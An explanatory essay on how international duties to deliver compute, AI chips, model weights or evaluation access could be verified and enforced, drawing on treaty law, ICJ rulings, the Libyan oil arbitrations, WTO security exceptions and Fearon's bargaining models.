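# Enforcing International Duties to Hand Over Goods, Computing Power, Model Weights or Evaluation Access

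## Duties to deliver things rather than money

An in-kind obligation is a duty to deliver a specific thing or service rather than money. States have taken on such duties in peace settlements, nuclear agreements and health programmes, where they promised coal, reactor fuel and vaccines. A state could now also promise artificial intelligence (AI) chips, running time on chips, a copy of a trained model, or permission for outsiders to test one. No known treaty yet obliges a state to hand over a leading AI model, so most of the evidence on whether states would keep such a promise comes from earlier agreements about other goods.

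The party that owes the delivery is the obligor, and the party that can claim it is the obligee. When the obligor fails to deliver, the obligee can seek compensation or specific performance, in which a court or tribunal orders the obligor to deliver the promised thing.

Verifying a breach means establishing that the obligor delivered nothing, or delivered something worse than it promised. Enforcing the duty means bringing about delivery, or making the consequences of failure severe enough that the obligor prefers to deliver. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between "visibility" and "enforcement", and points out that legal penalties are possible only if the legal system knows that a violation occurred. But verification alone does not secure delivery, since an obligee may have satellite pictures showing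 that the coal trains never left the mine and still have no coal for its power station.

### Why money is easier to enforce

An obligee that receives money can buy the missing goods or something it wants more. For this reason, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, think recipients may value a financial transfer above an equivalent transfer in kind. Money is also fungible, which removes most disputes about quality. Interest is the conventional compensation for late payment, but there is no equivalent for a vaccine that arrives after the epidemic.

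Commercial contract law shows where ordinary courts have difficulty enforcing duties to deliver things rather than money. It is only an analogy here, because a state that defies a court, unlike a firm, usually doesn't face a bailiff. The Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a model code from the intergovernmental institute UNIDROIT, let a creditor demand payment and sue for it in nearly every case. For other duties, UNIDROIT's *Chapter 7* gives the party owed the duty a right to performance unless performance is impossible or unreasonably burdensome, that party can reasonably get the same thing from another source, the task is exclusively personal (such as a world-famous architect's design for a city hall), or that party waits too long to ask.

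UNIDROIT, however, groups the delivery of goods with the payment of money, as duties that ordinary execution can normally enforce. It sees the difficulty in duties to *do* something that only the obligor can easily do. A bailiff who can load coal onto a lorry has no comparable way to obtain cooperation. For AI, this distinction probably matters more than the one between money and things, because several of the promises at issue are promises to cooperate.

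A party that also owes something to the other side can use set-off, which deducts one debt from the other. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 8* gives the case of a builder who owes 100,000 Australian dollars for a plot of land and has built the seller a house for 200,000. Once the builder gives notice, the seller owes only the remaining 100,000. Set-off works only for debts of the same kind, such as money against money or grain against grain of the same kind. Under such a rule, a state waiting for vaccines could not deduct them from the natural gas or the AI model it owes the vaccine producer, unless both agreed. UNIDROIT would count crude oil from two different sources as the same kind if the buyer could use either, so two states that owed each other computing time might be able to use set-off.

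Money also moves across borders, where foreign courts can intercept it. Investors hold arbitral awards against Spain worth more than €2.3 billion, including interest, for cuts to renewable energy subsidies. Belgium has now attached about €840 million in payments from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to the Spanish state company Enaire, according to El Periódico's *Un fondo buitre embarga 840 millones a España y presiona al Gobierno* (2026). Spain has settled only one of the awards, for €32 million, after an earlier and smaller attachment of the same kind.

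The law behind many such claims explicitly favours money. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, administers arbitration between foreign investors and states. A winner can ask the courts of any member state to enforce the pecuniary part of an award, as ICSID's *Recognition and Enforcement* explains, although national rules on sovereign immunity from execution still apply. ICSID tribunals can also order specific performance, but the ICSID Convention does not oblige member states to enforce such orders. Steptoe's *Enforcing Non-Pecuniary Obligations in an ICSID Award*, a law firm note, identifies another route through the New York Convention, a separate treaty on arbitral awards that is not limited to money. This narrows the gap between enforcing payment and enforcing other duties but does not close it, because a court can act only on what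 it can reach. A judge in Brussels, for example, can freeze a bank transfer but has no means of switching on a data centre in another country.

Duties to pay money are easier to enforce than duties to deliver things, but enforcing them can still be hard. The European Commission regards payment to European companies under the awards against Spain as unlawful state aid and has opened proceedings against Belgium for handling the claims. Cándido reports in *US authorises new seizures against Spain worth another 41 million euros* that one debt of €28 million has grown to $47.6 million through delay, interest and legal costs, and that a US court has now let the creditors trace Spanish assets in any federal district. Spain intends to keep resisting even after the US Supreme Court declined to take up its petition, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*. Promises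 of money can also fail where no creditor holds an award. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. That target is a political aim and creates no debt.

### Four objects of delivery

*Compute* is the chips, and the running time on them, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. *Evaluation access* is the permission and practical means for outsiders to test a model, from sending it questions to inspecting its weights.

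A chip is a physical good, like coal or vaccines, but running time on a chip that stays in the obligor's data centre is a service, which differs from a good in almost every respect that matters here. The table therefore uses "compute" only for running time. Its entries for seizure and for evaluation access are based on reasoning rather than case law, because no state has yet litigated these questions.

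| | Physical goods (coal, vaccines, chips) | Compute (running time) | Model weights | Evaluation access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does delivery use up the obligor's stock? | Yes | Yes, hour by hour | No; the obligor keeps its own copy | No, apart from staff time and some compute |
| Can the obligor take it back? | Rarely, once the goods have crossed the border | Yes, for all future hours | Ordinarily no | Yes for future tests; no for what evaluators have learned |
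| Could the obligee seize it? | Sometimes, if a cargo lies within a willing court's reach | Hardly; the chips run on the obligor's soil | Not by ordinary execution; theft is possible | No; testing needs the obligor's cooperation |
| How does one measure quality? | Weight, grade, potency, chip specifications | Operations per second, memory, connection speed, hours | Test results, which do not show whether a better model exists | Depth of access, time, and whether the tested model is the one in use |
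| Can money replace it? | Usually, where a market has stock | Often, if the obligee may rent elsewhere | Partly, if a similar model is on sale or free to download | Poorly; compensation does not reveal what the model can do |

Compute and weights differ more than any other pair in the table. Sastry and colleagues call compute rival and excludable because a chip busy with one party's work cannot do another's, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out, by unplugging it if necessary. They rate compute high on how easily outsiders can detect it, withhold it and quantify it. They rate trained models low on detection and quantification and middling on exclusion. Copies of a model are easy to move, and running one takes far less hardware than training did.

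Anyone drafting a promise must therefore choose between sharing that can be revoked and sharing that cannot. Dennis and colleagues observe that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing time, while widely distributed AI capabilities may be practically impossible to recall. Revocable sharing leaves the obligee exposed for the whole life of the agreement, since the obligor can stop at any time. Handing over weights ends that exposure, but the obligor has good reason to delay a transfer it cannot reverse.

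Whether money can replace a thing depends on the market as much as on the thing itself. In one UNIDROIT illustration, a buyer in a country short of foreign exchange pays $100,000 in advance for a standard machine that is never delivered. Other suppliers have the machine, but UNIDROIT still lets the buyer insist on delivery because it would be unreasonable to expect it to buy the machine elsewhere. A state shut out of the chip market by export controls would have a similar but stronger complaint, since it might not be able to buy the chips even with ample cash.

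### How delivery can weaken the obligor

Paying money also costs the payer something, but the payer chooses what to give up. It can borrow, tax or cut an unpopular programme. A party that owes something in kind must hand over the particular thing it promised, which may be what it values most at the time. The harm comes in three forms.

The obligor loses what it delivers. A state that ships 10,000 chips loses little if it has spares, but otherwise one of its own projects slows down or stops. The same is true of coal and vaccines, and of computing time for as long as the agreement lasts.

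An obligor that delivers model weights can still run the model as before, but its *relative capability*, meaning what it can do compared with its rivals, falls because the obligee can now run the model too. The size of this loss depends on who the obligee is. Dennis and colleagues stress that AI resources depend on one another, so a large amount of one may be worth little without the rest. Weights will therefore narrow the gap less when the obligee is a state with few chips and few engineers than when it is a near-equal. Dennis and colleagues also expect states to hold back AI resources when sharing would diminish their competitive advantage, so a state will be least willing to deliver weights to a near-equal, which gains the most from them.

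Evaluation access can expose secrets even when it leaves the obligor's stock and lead intact. Testers who probe a model for weeks may learn where its safeguards fail, what its owner uses it for, or how its owner trained it, even if the obligee wants only assurance that the model is safe. Without precautions, testers who inspect the weights could leave with a copy, and the obligor would then lose its lead too. These risks are inferred from what testing involves, not from recorded incidents, though Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of overseeing compute, a related activity.

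The three forms overlap in practice. Shipping chips to a rival reduces both the sender's stock and its lead, and handing over model weights reveals something about how the owner built the model.

### A worked example: one tenth of the running time

Suppose a state has 100,000 identical AI chips and owes another state 10% of their running time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chips can supply 876 million chip-hours and the state owes 87.6 million of them, equivalent to 10,000 chips running around the clock. The chip count and the 10% share are invented, as are later figures unless a source is cited.

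In a slack year, the state's own work fills 85% of its chip-hours and leaves 131.4 million idle. The state can deliver everything it owes from those idle hours, provided they come when the obligee can use them. The main cost is then electricity and wear. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of an eight-chip system of the 2024 generation at 10.2 kilowatts, so 10,000 such chips would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling and networking. A state that runs 100,000 chips can afford this.

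Now suppose the state needs every chip. A training run that would have taken 90 days on the full fleet takes 100 days on the remaining 90,000 chips, if speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. If the chips serve users instead, one request in ten waits or goes unanswered. The treaty text and the number of hours owed are the same in both years, but keeping the promise required almost no sacrifice when the state made it and requires a substantial one by the time it falls due. An obligee that can foresee this has reason to doubt the promise from the start, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

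The effect of the transfer also depends on who the obligee is. If the obligee is a rival that also has 100,000 chips, transferring 10,000 chips' worth of time leaves the obligor with 90,000 and the rival with 110,000, a gap of 20,000. Even in the slack year, when the obligor gives up no work, a rival that keeps all its own chips busy gains a tenth more working compute, so the obligor's working compute falls from 85% of the rival's to about 77%.

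An obligor under this pressure can comply on paper rather than refuse. "Ten per cent of running time" sets the number of hours but not what happens during them, so the obligor has at least three ways to deliver the required hours and keep most of the value.

A party that owes 10% of its chip-hours can meet the duty with old chips. Suppose its fleet has 80,000 new chips and 20,000 old ones that each do a fifth of the work of a new one. Ten thousand of the old chips supply exactly 10% of the chip-hours. But they do only the work of 2,000 new chips, while the whole fleet does the work of 84,000, so the party hands over 2.4% of its computing power.

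A party that owes computing power can assign chips with poor connections. Training a large model means splitting the job across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave most of them waiting. Ten thousand new chips split evenly among a hundred sites would satisfy any requirement that only counts chips. They could run many copies of an existing model, since Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but they would be nearly useless for training a new model of the largest size.

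A party that owes 10% of its computing power can also reach that figure by handing over its entire fleet during off-peak hours, for 2.4 hours a day starting at two in the morning. A training job can run this way, though it is tedious, by saving its progress each night and resuming the next, but a hospital service that has to answer doctors during the day cannot.

None of these tricks is hard to detect. The obligee can check the age of the chips with an inventory, the speed of the links with a short test run, and the time of day with a clock. Sastry and colleagues list operations per second, memory and chip-to-chip bandwidth as measurable chip specifications, so the parties could have written all of them into the promise. If they did not, better inspection will not help the obligee much. Even if it can prove exactly what it received, it may have trouble showing a breach, because the obligor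 did deliver the promised 10% of the running time.

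## What treaty law and court rulings provide when a state does not deliver

A state that promised computing power may deliver nothing, even if the treaty specifies chip speed, bandwidth and hours of the day. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires each party to perform a treaty in good faith. Article 27, as extracted in Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, prevents a party from citing its domestic law to justify non-performance. A government therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that its parliament refused the money or that its export-control statute blocks the shipment.

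The duty of good faith also gives a state some help when the other party complies only on paper. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that good faith obliges parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be realised. A state that owes computing time "for training large models" and provides it on its oldest chips would have trouble meeting that standard. If the treaty does not indicate what the computing time is for, the argument against that state is much weaker.

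### The excuses, and how Hungary fared with them

A state that admits it has not delivered can plead impossibility, changed circumstances or necessity. Hungary pleaded all three in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, with works at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Each state owed construction work, which makes this one of the few leading cases about performance in kind. Many Hungarians came to fear that the project would harm the river and the groundwater, and their government suspended work in 1989. In May 1992 it declared the treaty terminated, although the treaty had no termination clause.

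Under Article 61 of the Convention, a state can end a treaty for *impossibility* only if an object indispensable to carrying it out has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If the loss is temporary, the state may only suspend performance, and if its own breach caused the loss, it has no excuse. Hungary argued that the indispensable object was a joint investment compatible with protecting the environment, and that this no longer existed. The judges replied that the treaty already had procedures for adjusting the works to environmental needs, and that if joint operation had become impossible, it was because Hungary had not built its share. They also noted that the states negotiating the Convention had declined to extend Article 61 to a debtor in serious financial difficulty. A state that owed time on particular chips might therefore be excused if a data centre fire destroyed them, but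 not if it merely needed all its chips for its own training run.

*Changed circumstances* come under Article 62. Von Mehren (1981), in *International Arbitrations between States and Foreign Private Parties*, quotes its main conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what the obligor still has to do. In a 1973 fisheries case, the ICJ explained that the burden must grow until performance becomes "something essentially different" from the original undertaking. Hungary cited the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and advances in environmental knowledge. The Court did not think the drop in profitability, even if real, had transformed the parties' obligations. It also did not regard the new environmental knowledge as completely unforeseen, since the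 treaty allowed for it.

The state in the earlier example that owes 10% of its running time would fail this test, because a busy year does not change what it owes, and a state that signs a long agreement can foresee wanting the chips back.

An obligor that promised a copy of its best model has a better argument, because such models might go from drafting letters to breaking into power grids between signature and delivery. It could claim that handing over a weapon is essentially different from handing over office software. The obligee would reply that both sides knew AI was advancing, which was why it had asked for the *best* model. No known ruling covers such a case. The Court's treatment of scientific progress in Hungary's case favours the obligee, though the change there was far less dramatic.

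*Necessity* belongs to the law of state responsibility, which governs the consequences of a breach. The main text is the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), prepared by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. International courts treat many of the articles as statements of customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity only if it has no other way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the obligee, and the plea fails if the state helped cause the situation.

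The judges accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest. But they found that the dangers were too uncertain and distant to count as imminent, that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and that it had helped to create the situation. The condition about the obligee's interests did not decide that case, but it would matter a great deal in an epidemic. An obligor that keeps vaccines for its own population protects an essential interest by damaging the same interest in the state waiting for them. Even a successful plea of necessity mostly just delays performance, because the duty revives when the peril passes, and the obligee may still have a claim to compensation.

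### Remedies on paper

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), an obligor without an excuse still owes the delivery. Article 29 preserves the duty to perform after a breach, and Article 30 requires a state to end a continuing breach. For an obligee whose chips never arrived, these articles may be more useful than the better-known Article 35 on restitution, which requires restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act, when the obligee did not yet have the chips. The commentary adds that proportionality limits restitution but not the duty to end a breach. The obligee should therefore claim continued performance, at least while delivery is still possible and useful to it.

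The preference for restitution over money goes back to *The Factory At Chorzow* (1928), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia. The Court held that reparation should, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the illegal act, through restitution in kind or, where that is impossible, a payment of equal value. Lawyers have cited the passage in support of restitution ever since, but the factory was never returned. Germany and Poland agreed that its return was no longer possible, so they argued over money and settled before the Court had fixed a sum. Courts do sometimes order the return of particular things. In 1962 the ICJ found that Thailand had to return any sculptures and other objects its authorities had removed from the temple of Preah Vihear, which the Court had awarded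 to Cambodia.

Article 35 requires restitution only if it is materially possible and does not impose a burden "out of all proportion" to the benefit of receiving restitution instead of compensation. If the obligee can quickly rent equivalent computing time elsewhere, that benefit is small, and an obligor that would have to halt a large training run could reasonably offer money instead. If export controls shut the obligee out of the market, the benefit is large, and the same burden might not excuse the obligor. Where restitution does not make good the damage, Article 36 requires compensation for any loss measurable in money, including lost profits if the obligee can establish them. An obligee that never had the model would struggle to prove what it would have earned with it.

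A state that is owed a delivery can also stop performing its own obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to a bilateral treaty to suspend or terminate it after a material breach by the other party, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. This is useful if the state still owes the defaulting state something valuable. If it has already paid, or has already opened its laboratories to inspectors, suspension recovers nothing. Termination would also release the defaulting state from future deliveries, which may be what it wanted.

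A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a wronged state may take, within limits, to induce the wrongdoer to comply. According to the Commission's commentary, countermeasures, unlike set-off, need not involve debts of the same kind, so a state waiting for computing time could in principle withhold minerals it owes under a separate treaty. The wronged state must normally first call on the other state to comply, keep its response proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, choose measures that it can later reverse.

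Czechoslovakia went beyond these limits. After Hungary stopped work, Czechoslovakia built a substitute dam on its own territory and, in October 1992, began diverting the Danube into its own canal. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty first, but held that taking 80 to 90% of a shared river's water was disproportionate. Hungary gained little from this finding because it had declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, before the diversion began. The Court found both states in breach and called on them to carry out the treaty in light of what had happened since 1989, according to its press release on the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997).

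For AI agreements, the most restrictive condition on countermeasures is probably that they be reversible. A state that halts mineral shipments because it has not received the computing time it is owed can resume them once it does. If it instead published a rival's model weights on the internet, it could not recall them, so publication would be hard to defend as a countermeasure, however serious the original breach.

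### What Libya gave back

In the 1970s, three arbitrators decided what Libya owed foreign oil companies after taking their concessions, which were contracts to find and produce oil. These disputes concerned contracts with companies rather than treaties between states, but they are still unusually informative because the arbitrators chose different remedies under very similar contracts.

Libya nationalised BP's interests in December 1971, in retaliation for Britain's failure to stop Iran from occupying three islands in the Persian Gulf. According to Hansard (1973), the British parliamentary record, BP asked for restitution or full damages before turning to arbitration. The arbitrator, Gunnar Lagergren, ruled in October 1973 that BP was entitled only to damages and left the amount to be decided later. He found no principle common to Libyan and international law that would give BP its concession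 back. Von Mehren, who had been counsel to another oil company, thinks Lagergren worried too much about whether Libya would obey. He thinks a tribunal should decide what the parties owe and leave enforcement to bodies with executive power.

Texaco's subsidiary TOPCO and its partner lost their interests in 1973 and 1974. Their arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, decided in January 1977 that restitution is the preferred remedy unless it is impossible, that it was possible here, and that Libya had to perform the contracts. Less than three months later, a third arbitrator, Sobhi Mahmassani, refused restitution to the Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO), reasoning that it would require Libya to cancel its nationalisation, which would violate its sovereignty. In *LIAMCO v Libya* (1977), the company had asked for its concession back or about $207.7 million, and it received an award of about $79.9 million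 plus interest.

| | BP | TOPCO and partner | LIAMCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award on the merits | October 1973 | January 1977 | April 1977 |
| Remedy | Damages, amount left open | Restitution | About $79.9 million plus interest |
| Known settlement | £17.4 million in cash | $152 million of crude oil | Undisclosed terms, 1981 |
| Did the company get its concession back? | No | No | No |

Karbal & Co's *Oil & Gas Disputes* (2021), an article by a law firm with an office in Tripoli, gives the settlement figures for BP and TOPCO. Under the TOPCO settlement, Libya agreed to deliver oil over 15 months, and the companies ended their case. The arbitrator had ordered Libya to restore their contracts, but they accepted oil worth a fixed amount instead.

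BP's £17.4 million was about 7% of the £240 million at which the British government had estimated the company's seized interests (Hansard, 1973). The settlement may have been worth more than that, since a cash figure can leave out debts that the parties cancelled against each other. The companies owned different fields, oil prices rose steeply between the first taking and the later settlements, and Libya had singled out BP to punish Britain, so the cases do not establish that an order for restitution produces a better settlement than an order for damages. They do show that even a company with a clear order for restitution may prefer a smaller delivery that it can obtain.

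### Shortages and security in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, sometimes gives an obligee a second legal claim. Article XI bars most export prohibitions and quotas. It can prevent a government from blocking a shipment that a company is willing to make, but it does not require anyone to supply goods. Its exceptions apply when obligors are most tempted to keep what they owe.

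Article XI:2(a) permits export restrictions "temporarily applied" to prevent or relieve critical shortages of food or other products essential to the exporting country. In *China – Raw Materials* (2012), the WTO's Appellate Body considered Chinese export limits on a grade of bauxite used in steelmaking. The WTO panel that first heard the case had accepted that this bauxite was essential to China. The limits had lasted for about a decade, and China defended them by arguing that its reserves would run out in 16 years. The Appellate Body interpreted "temporarily" as meeting a passing need, and it required a shortage serious enough to be decisive. A government could probably use this exception after an earthquake at its main chip factory. It would have more trouble if AI chips were scarce every year because of high demand.

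The security exception in Article XXI is wider. A state may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken during a war or other emergency in international relations. Governments including the United States have argued that the phrase "it considers necessary" leaves the decision entirely to the state taking the action.

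When a state restricts trade on security grounds, a WTO panel can decide whether an emergency exists. A panel held this in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), which concerned Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. In an emergency, a state largely defines its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausible as a way of protecting them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the test. The United States lost in 2022, when panels reviewing its steel and aluminium tariffs found that worldwide overcapacity was not serious enough to count as an emergency. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear the case because the United States had blocked new appointments. Under WTO rules, a panel report is not binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can currently keep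 a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

A state that withholds chips from a rival could try to rely on Article XXI's clause on military supply instead of its clause on emergencies, if it can plausibly link the chips to military users. Article XXI also lets a state refuse to furnish information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A government could use this to refuse evaluation access, by claiming that almost any serious test of a frontier model would reveal such information.

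These exceptions apply to duties under the GATT itself. They do not excuse a state from delivering 10,000 chips promised under a separate treaty, unless that treaty contains a similar clause. Negotiators often copy such clauses from trade agreements. The state that is owed the chips has good reason to object, because a broad security exception could let the other state choose whether to share the strategic technology it promised. Paid or promised use of chips located in another country is a service and falls under a different WTO agreement, which has a comparable security exception.

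### From a favourable ruling to a delivery

A party that has not received what it is owed first needs a court that can hear its claim. International courts can hear a case only if the states involved consent, which they can do for a single dispute, in a treaty clause or through a general declaration. The International Court of Justice could decide the Danube case because Hungary and Slovakia signed a special agreement to submit it. The United States and China, the two states most likely to owe advanced AI systems to others, do not accept the Court's jurisdiction through a general declaration. A treaty that obliges either of them to deliver something should therefore contain its own clause on disputes.

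A state that wins at the ICJ and receives nothing may turn to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. But Von Mehren cites 1960 research by the lawyer Oscar Schachter, who found that losing parties had refused to carry out only a few of many hundreds of international awards and judgments. States had agreed to submit those disputes, though, and they are less likely to agree when losing would mean giving up a strategic advantage. Schachter's count is therefore weak evidence that a state would hand over its best model to a rival.

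The obligee may then try to seize the state's property, but state immunity limits this. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the ICJ ruled against Italy for allowing a legal charge on a German cultural centre near Lake Como. It held that a national court may take such measures against a foreign state's property only if the state uses the property for commercial or non-governmental purposes, has expressly consented to the measures, or has set the property aside to satisfy the claim.

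LIAMCO's case shows how much work this takes. In February 1979 it obtained attachments in France on money belonging or owing to Libya and 19 Libyan banks and companies. According to von Mehren, a Paris court lifted them within a month because it could not immediately separate public funds from commercial ones. LIAMCO had also attached Libyan assets at six banks in Zurich, but Switzerland's highest court cancelled that order in 1980, ruling that the dispute had too little connection with Switzerland. The Eurocontrol attachment in Belgium shows that creditors can sometimes do better, at least when they seek only money.

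State immunity doesn't protect chips and weights that belong to private companies, but a creditor of the state normally has no claim on them because the companies usually don't owe the debt. A buyer with a contract can sue its supplier, as the European Union did when AstraZeneca delivered its vaccines late. A state that has only another government's promise must rely on that government to obtain the goods from their owner.

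The government that owes delivery therefore needs power under its own law to buy, requisition or compel. Under Article 27, it is still responsible internationally if it lacks that power, but this responsibility does not give it the power. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had to review the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals whom it had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court agreed that the judgment bound the country internationally, but held that it was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make it so on his own. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the Mexican nationals, that August without the review. A president might likewise lack the power to hand over a company's model weights on the basis of a treaty alone.

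Existing AI statutes address only part of the problem. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models for its own evaluations, but this power does not extend to delivering their weights to a foreign state. A government that seizes weights or chips may have to compensate the owner, and foreign shareholders may bring investment claims like those the oil companies brought against Libya. An obligee can reduce these risks by insisting that the obligor pass the necessary legislation, and preferably sign contracts with the companies, before the treaty enters into force, though a future parliament could still repeal the legislation.

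The law on what an obligor owes is fairly demanding, and a well-drafted treaty can make it more so. The treaty text and a ruling can establish that an obligee is owed a certain number of chip-hours, on chips of a stated speed, by a stated date, but they cannot establish that the obligor will provide them. Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros, although the Court rejected every excuse it offered. But by 1997 both states had given up the plan to run the system for peak power, and the Court no longer saw any point in building the dam. Slovakia returned to the Court in 1998 to complain that Hungary was not carrying out the judgment, and withdrew that request in 2017 without a further ruling.

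## Bargaining models of promises that weaken the party keeping them

A state that can safely ignore a court's ruling will deliver only if it expects to do better by delivering than by refusing. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of that choice. These models are useful for working out which quantities matter and why a promise that both sides made sincerely can fail when it falls due, but they are too crude to forecast what a particular government will do.

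### One delivery against later cooperation

Suppose a delivery costs the obligor 10 today, in any unit, and keeps alive a relationship worth 2 to it in every later period, after subtracting whatever else it will owe. If it refuses, the other side ends the relationship for good. The obligor values later gains less than present ones. Its *discount factor*, written δ, is the value today of one unit that arrives next period, so the whole stream of later gains is worth 2δ/(1−δ). The obligor delivers only if

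2δ/(1−δ) ≥ 10,

which requires a δ of at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

If a shortage triples the cost to 30, the obligor delivers only when δ is at least 15/16, or about 0.94. A government with a δ of 0.9 values the relationship at 18, so it delivers in an ordinary year and refuses in the shortage.

The discount factor must also reflect the chance that the relationship will end. A government might have a δ of 0.95 if it were sure the relationship would continue. If it sees a one-in-seven chance each period that an election, a coup or a new technology will end the arrangement, its effective δ falls to about 0.81, and it refuses even in an ordinary year. A known end date is worse still, because the obligor has no later cooperation to lose when the final delivery falls due.

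Political scientists call the weight of these later gains the shadow of the future, and many concluded that a longer shadow makes cooperation more likely. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees that a longer shadow makes an agreement easier to enforce. But states must first settle the terms, and he argues that a long shadow makes them bargain harder, because a slightly better share is worth more the longer it will last.

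Suppose a party can accept 2 a period starting now, or hold out for 3 a period. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting now is worth 20, while getting 3 a period starting one period later is worth 27. Holding out is still better if it takes three periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, the party does better to sign at once, but it will then break any promise that requires it to give up more than 2. The states most likely to keep a burdensome promise may therefore take longest to make it. Fearon thinks this pattern may fit the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the usual theory does.

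### When the delivery changes the odds

In the calculation so far, the relationship is worth 2 a period whatever the obligor hands over. That is plausible for coal but doubtful for model weights, since an obligee that holds a copy may need the obligor less and be better able to threaten it. Fearon (1996) models this kind of problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*.

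In the model, two states divide a territory afresh in each period. The territory yields both benefits and military strength, so today's division fixes each side's odds in a war tomorrow. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. When the model is applied to deliveries, the proposing state is the recipient, the other state is the obligor, and the territory stands for any resource that is both useful and a source of power, as compute may be.

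In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning a conflict equals the share it holds. Fearon shows that the recipient then demands and gets an extra c(1−δ)² in each period, where c is the obligor's cost of conflict and δ is the discount factor. If c = 1 and δ = 0.9, each concession is 1 × (1−0.9)² = 0.01 of the whole.

An obligor starts with half of the resource, which is worth 1 a period, or 10 in total. Fighting gives it an even chance of that 10, minus the cost of 1, so fighting is worth 4. If it concedes 0.01 instead, it gets 0.49 now and enters the next period with a 0.49 chance of winning a fight. Fighting would then be worth 3.9, or 3.51 after discounting. The total is again 4, so the obligor has no reason to fight. It faces the same choice in the next period from a slightly worse position, and after 50 periods it has nothing left. The economist Thomas Schelling called this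 approach "salami tactics".

The obligor is far less willing to concede a resource because handing it over shifts power. If the resource were valuable to own but had no effect on power, the obligor would concede 0.1 at once and the recipient could extract no more. A more patient obligor concedes even less at a time. With a δ of 0.99 and the same cost of conflict, each concession shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001. Patience makes a government more likely to keep a promise that doesn't affect the balance of power, but less willing to hand over anything that does.

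If a single delivery replaces the small slices and raises the recipient's odds from 0.5 to 0.8, the obligor refuses. Refusing and fighting is still worth 4 to the obligor. If it accepts, its own odds fall to 0.2, and from the next period the recipient can push it down to the value of fighting at those odds, which is 1. Accepting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, even if the obligor keeps the entire resource for one last period. Both sides could gain if the recipient left the obligor, say, 0.45 a period permanently, which would be worth 4.5 to the obligor. But the recipient cannot make that promise believable, because after the delivery it can demand much more.

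Small steps can succeed where the large transfer fails because the obligor never faces a loss big enough to be worth fighting over. Thirty concessions of 0.01 would leave it with the same odds of 0.2 that it refused to accept at once, but it would have had thirty periods of use in the meantime. This is the theoretical case for delivering in stages, and it applies only to things that can be divided. Fearon finds that if the smallest possible concession has a fixed size, a sufficiently patient state will refuse even that. Chips and computing hours divide easily, but half of a model's weights are ordinarily useless, and delivering the last missing part may bring nearly all the gain in power at once.

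Whether concessions stop depends on how resources turn into strength. If small changes in resources greatly change the odds of winning when the sides are nearly equal, the weaker side loses almost everything over time. If they change the odds only a little, concessions lead to a stable division. For example, if a gain of ten points in share adds only five points to the odds, then under Fearon's formula, with the same cost and discount factor, a recipient that starts with half stops at 70%. Nobody knows which pattern AI follows, but if a lead helps a state build the next, better model, that would suggest the first, more dangerous one.

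### If refusal means no deal

Most refusals to deliver do not start wars. If the obligor can refuse and keep its half, refusing is worth 5 instead of 4, because it avoids the cost of conflict. Permanently conceding even 0.01 would then leave it with 4.9, so the recipient can no longer extort the concession and must offer something worth at least 0.1 in return. Fearon conjectures that where both sides must agree to any change, a division lasts as long as neither side would rather fight than accept it forever.

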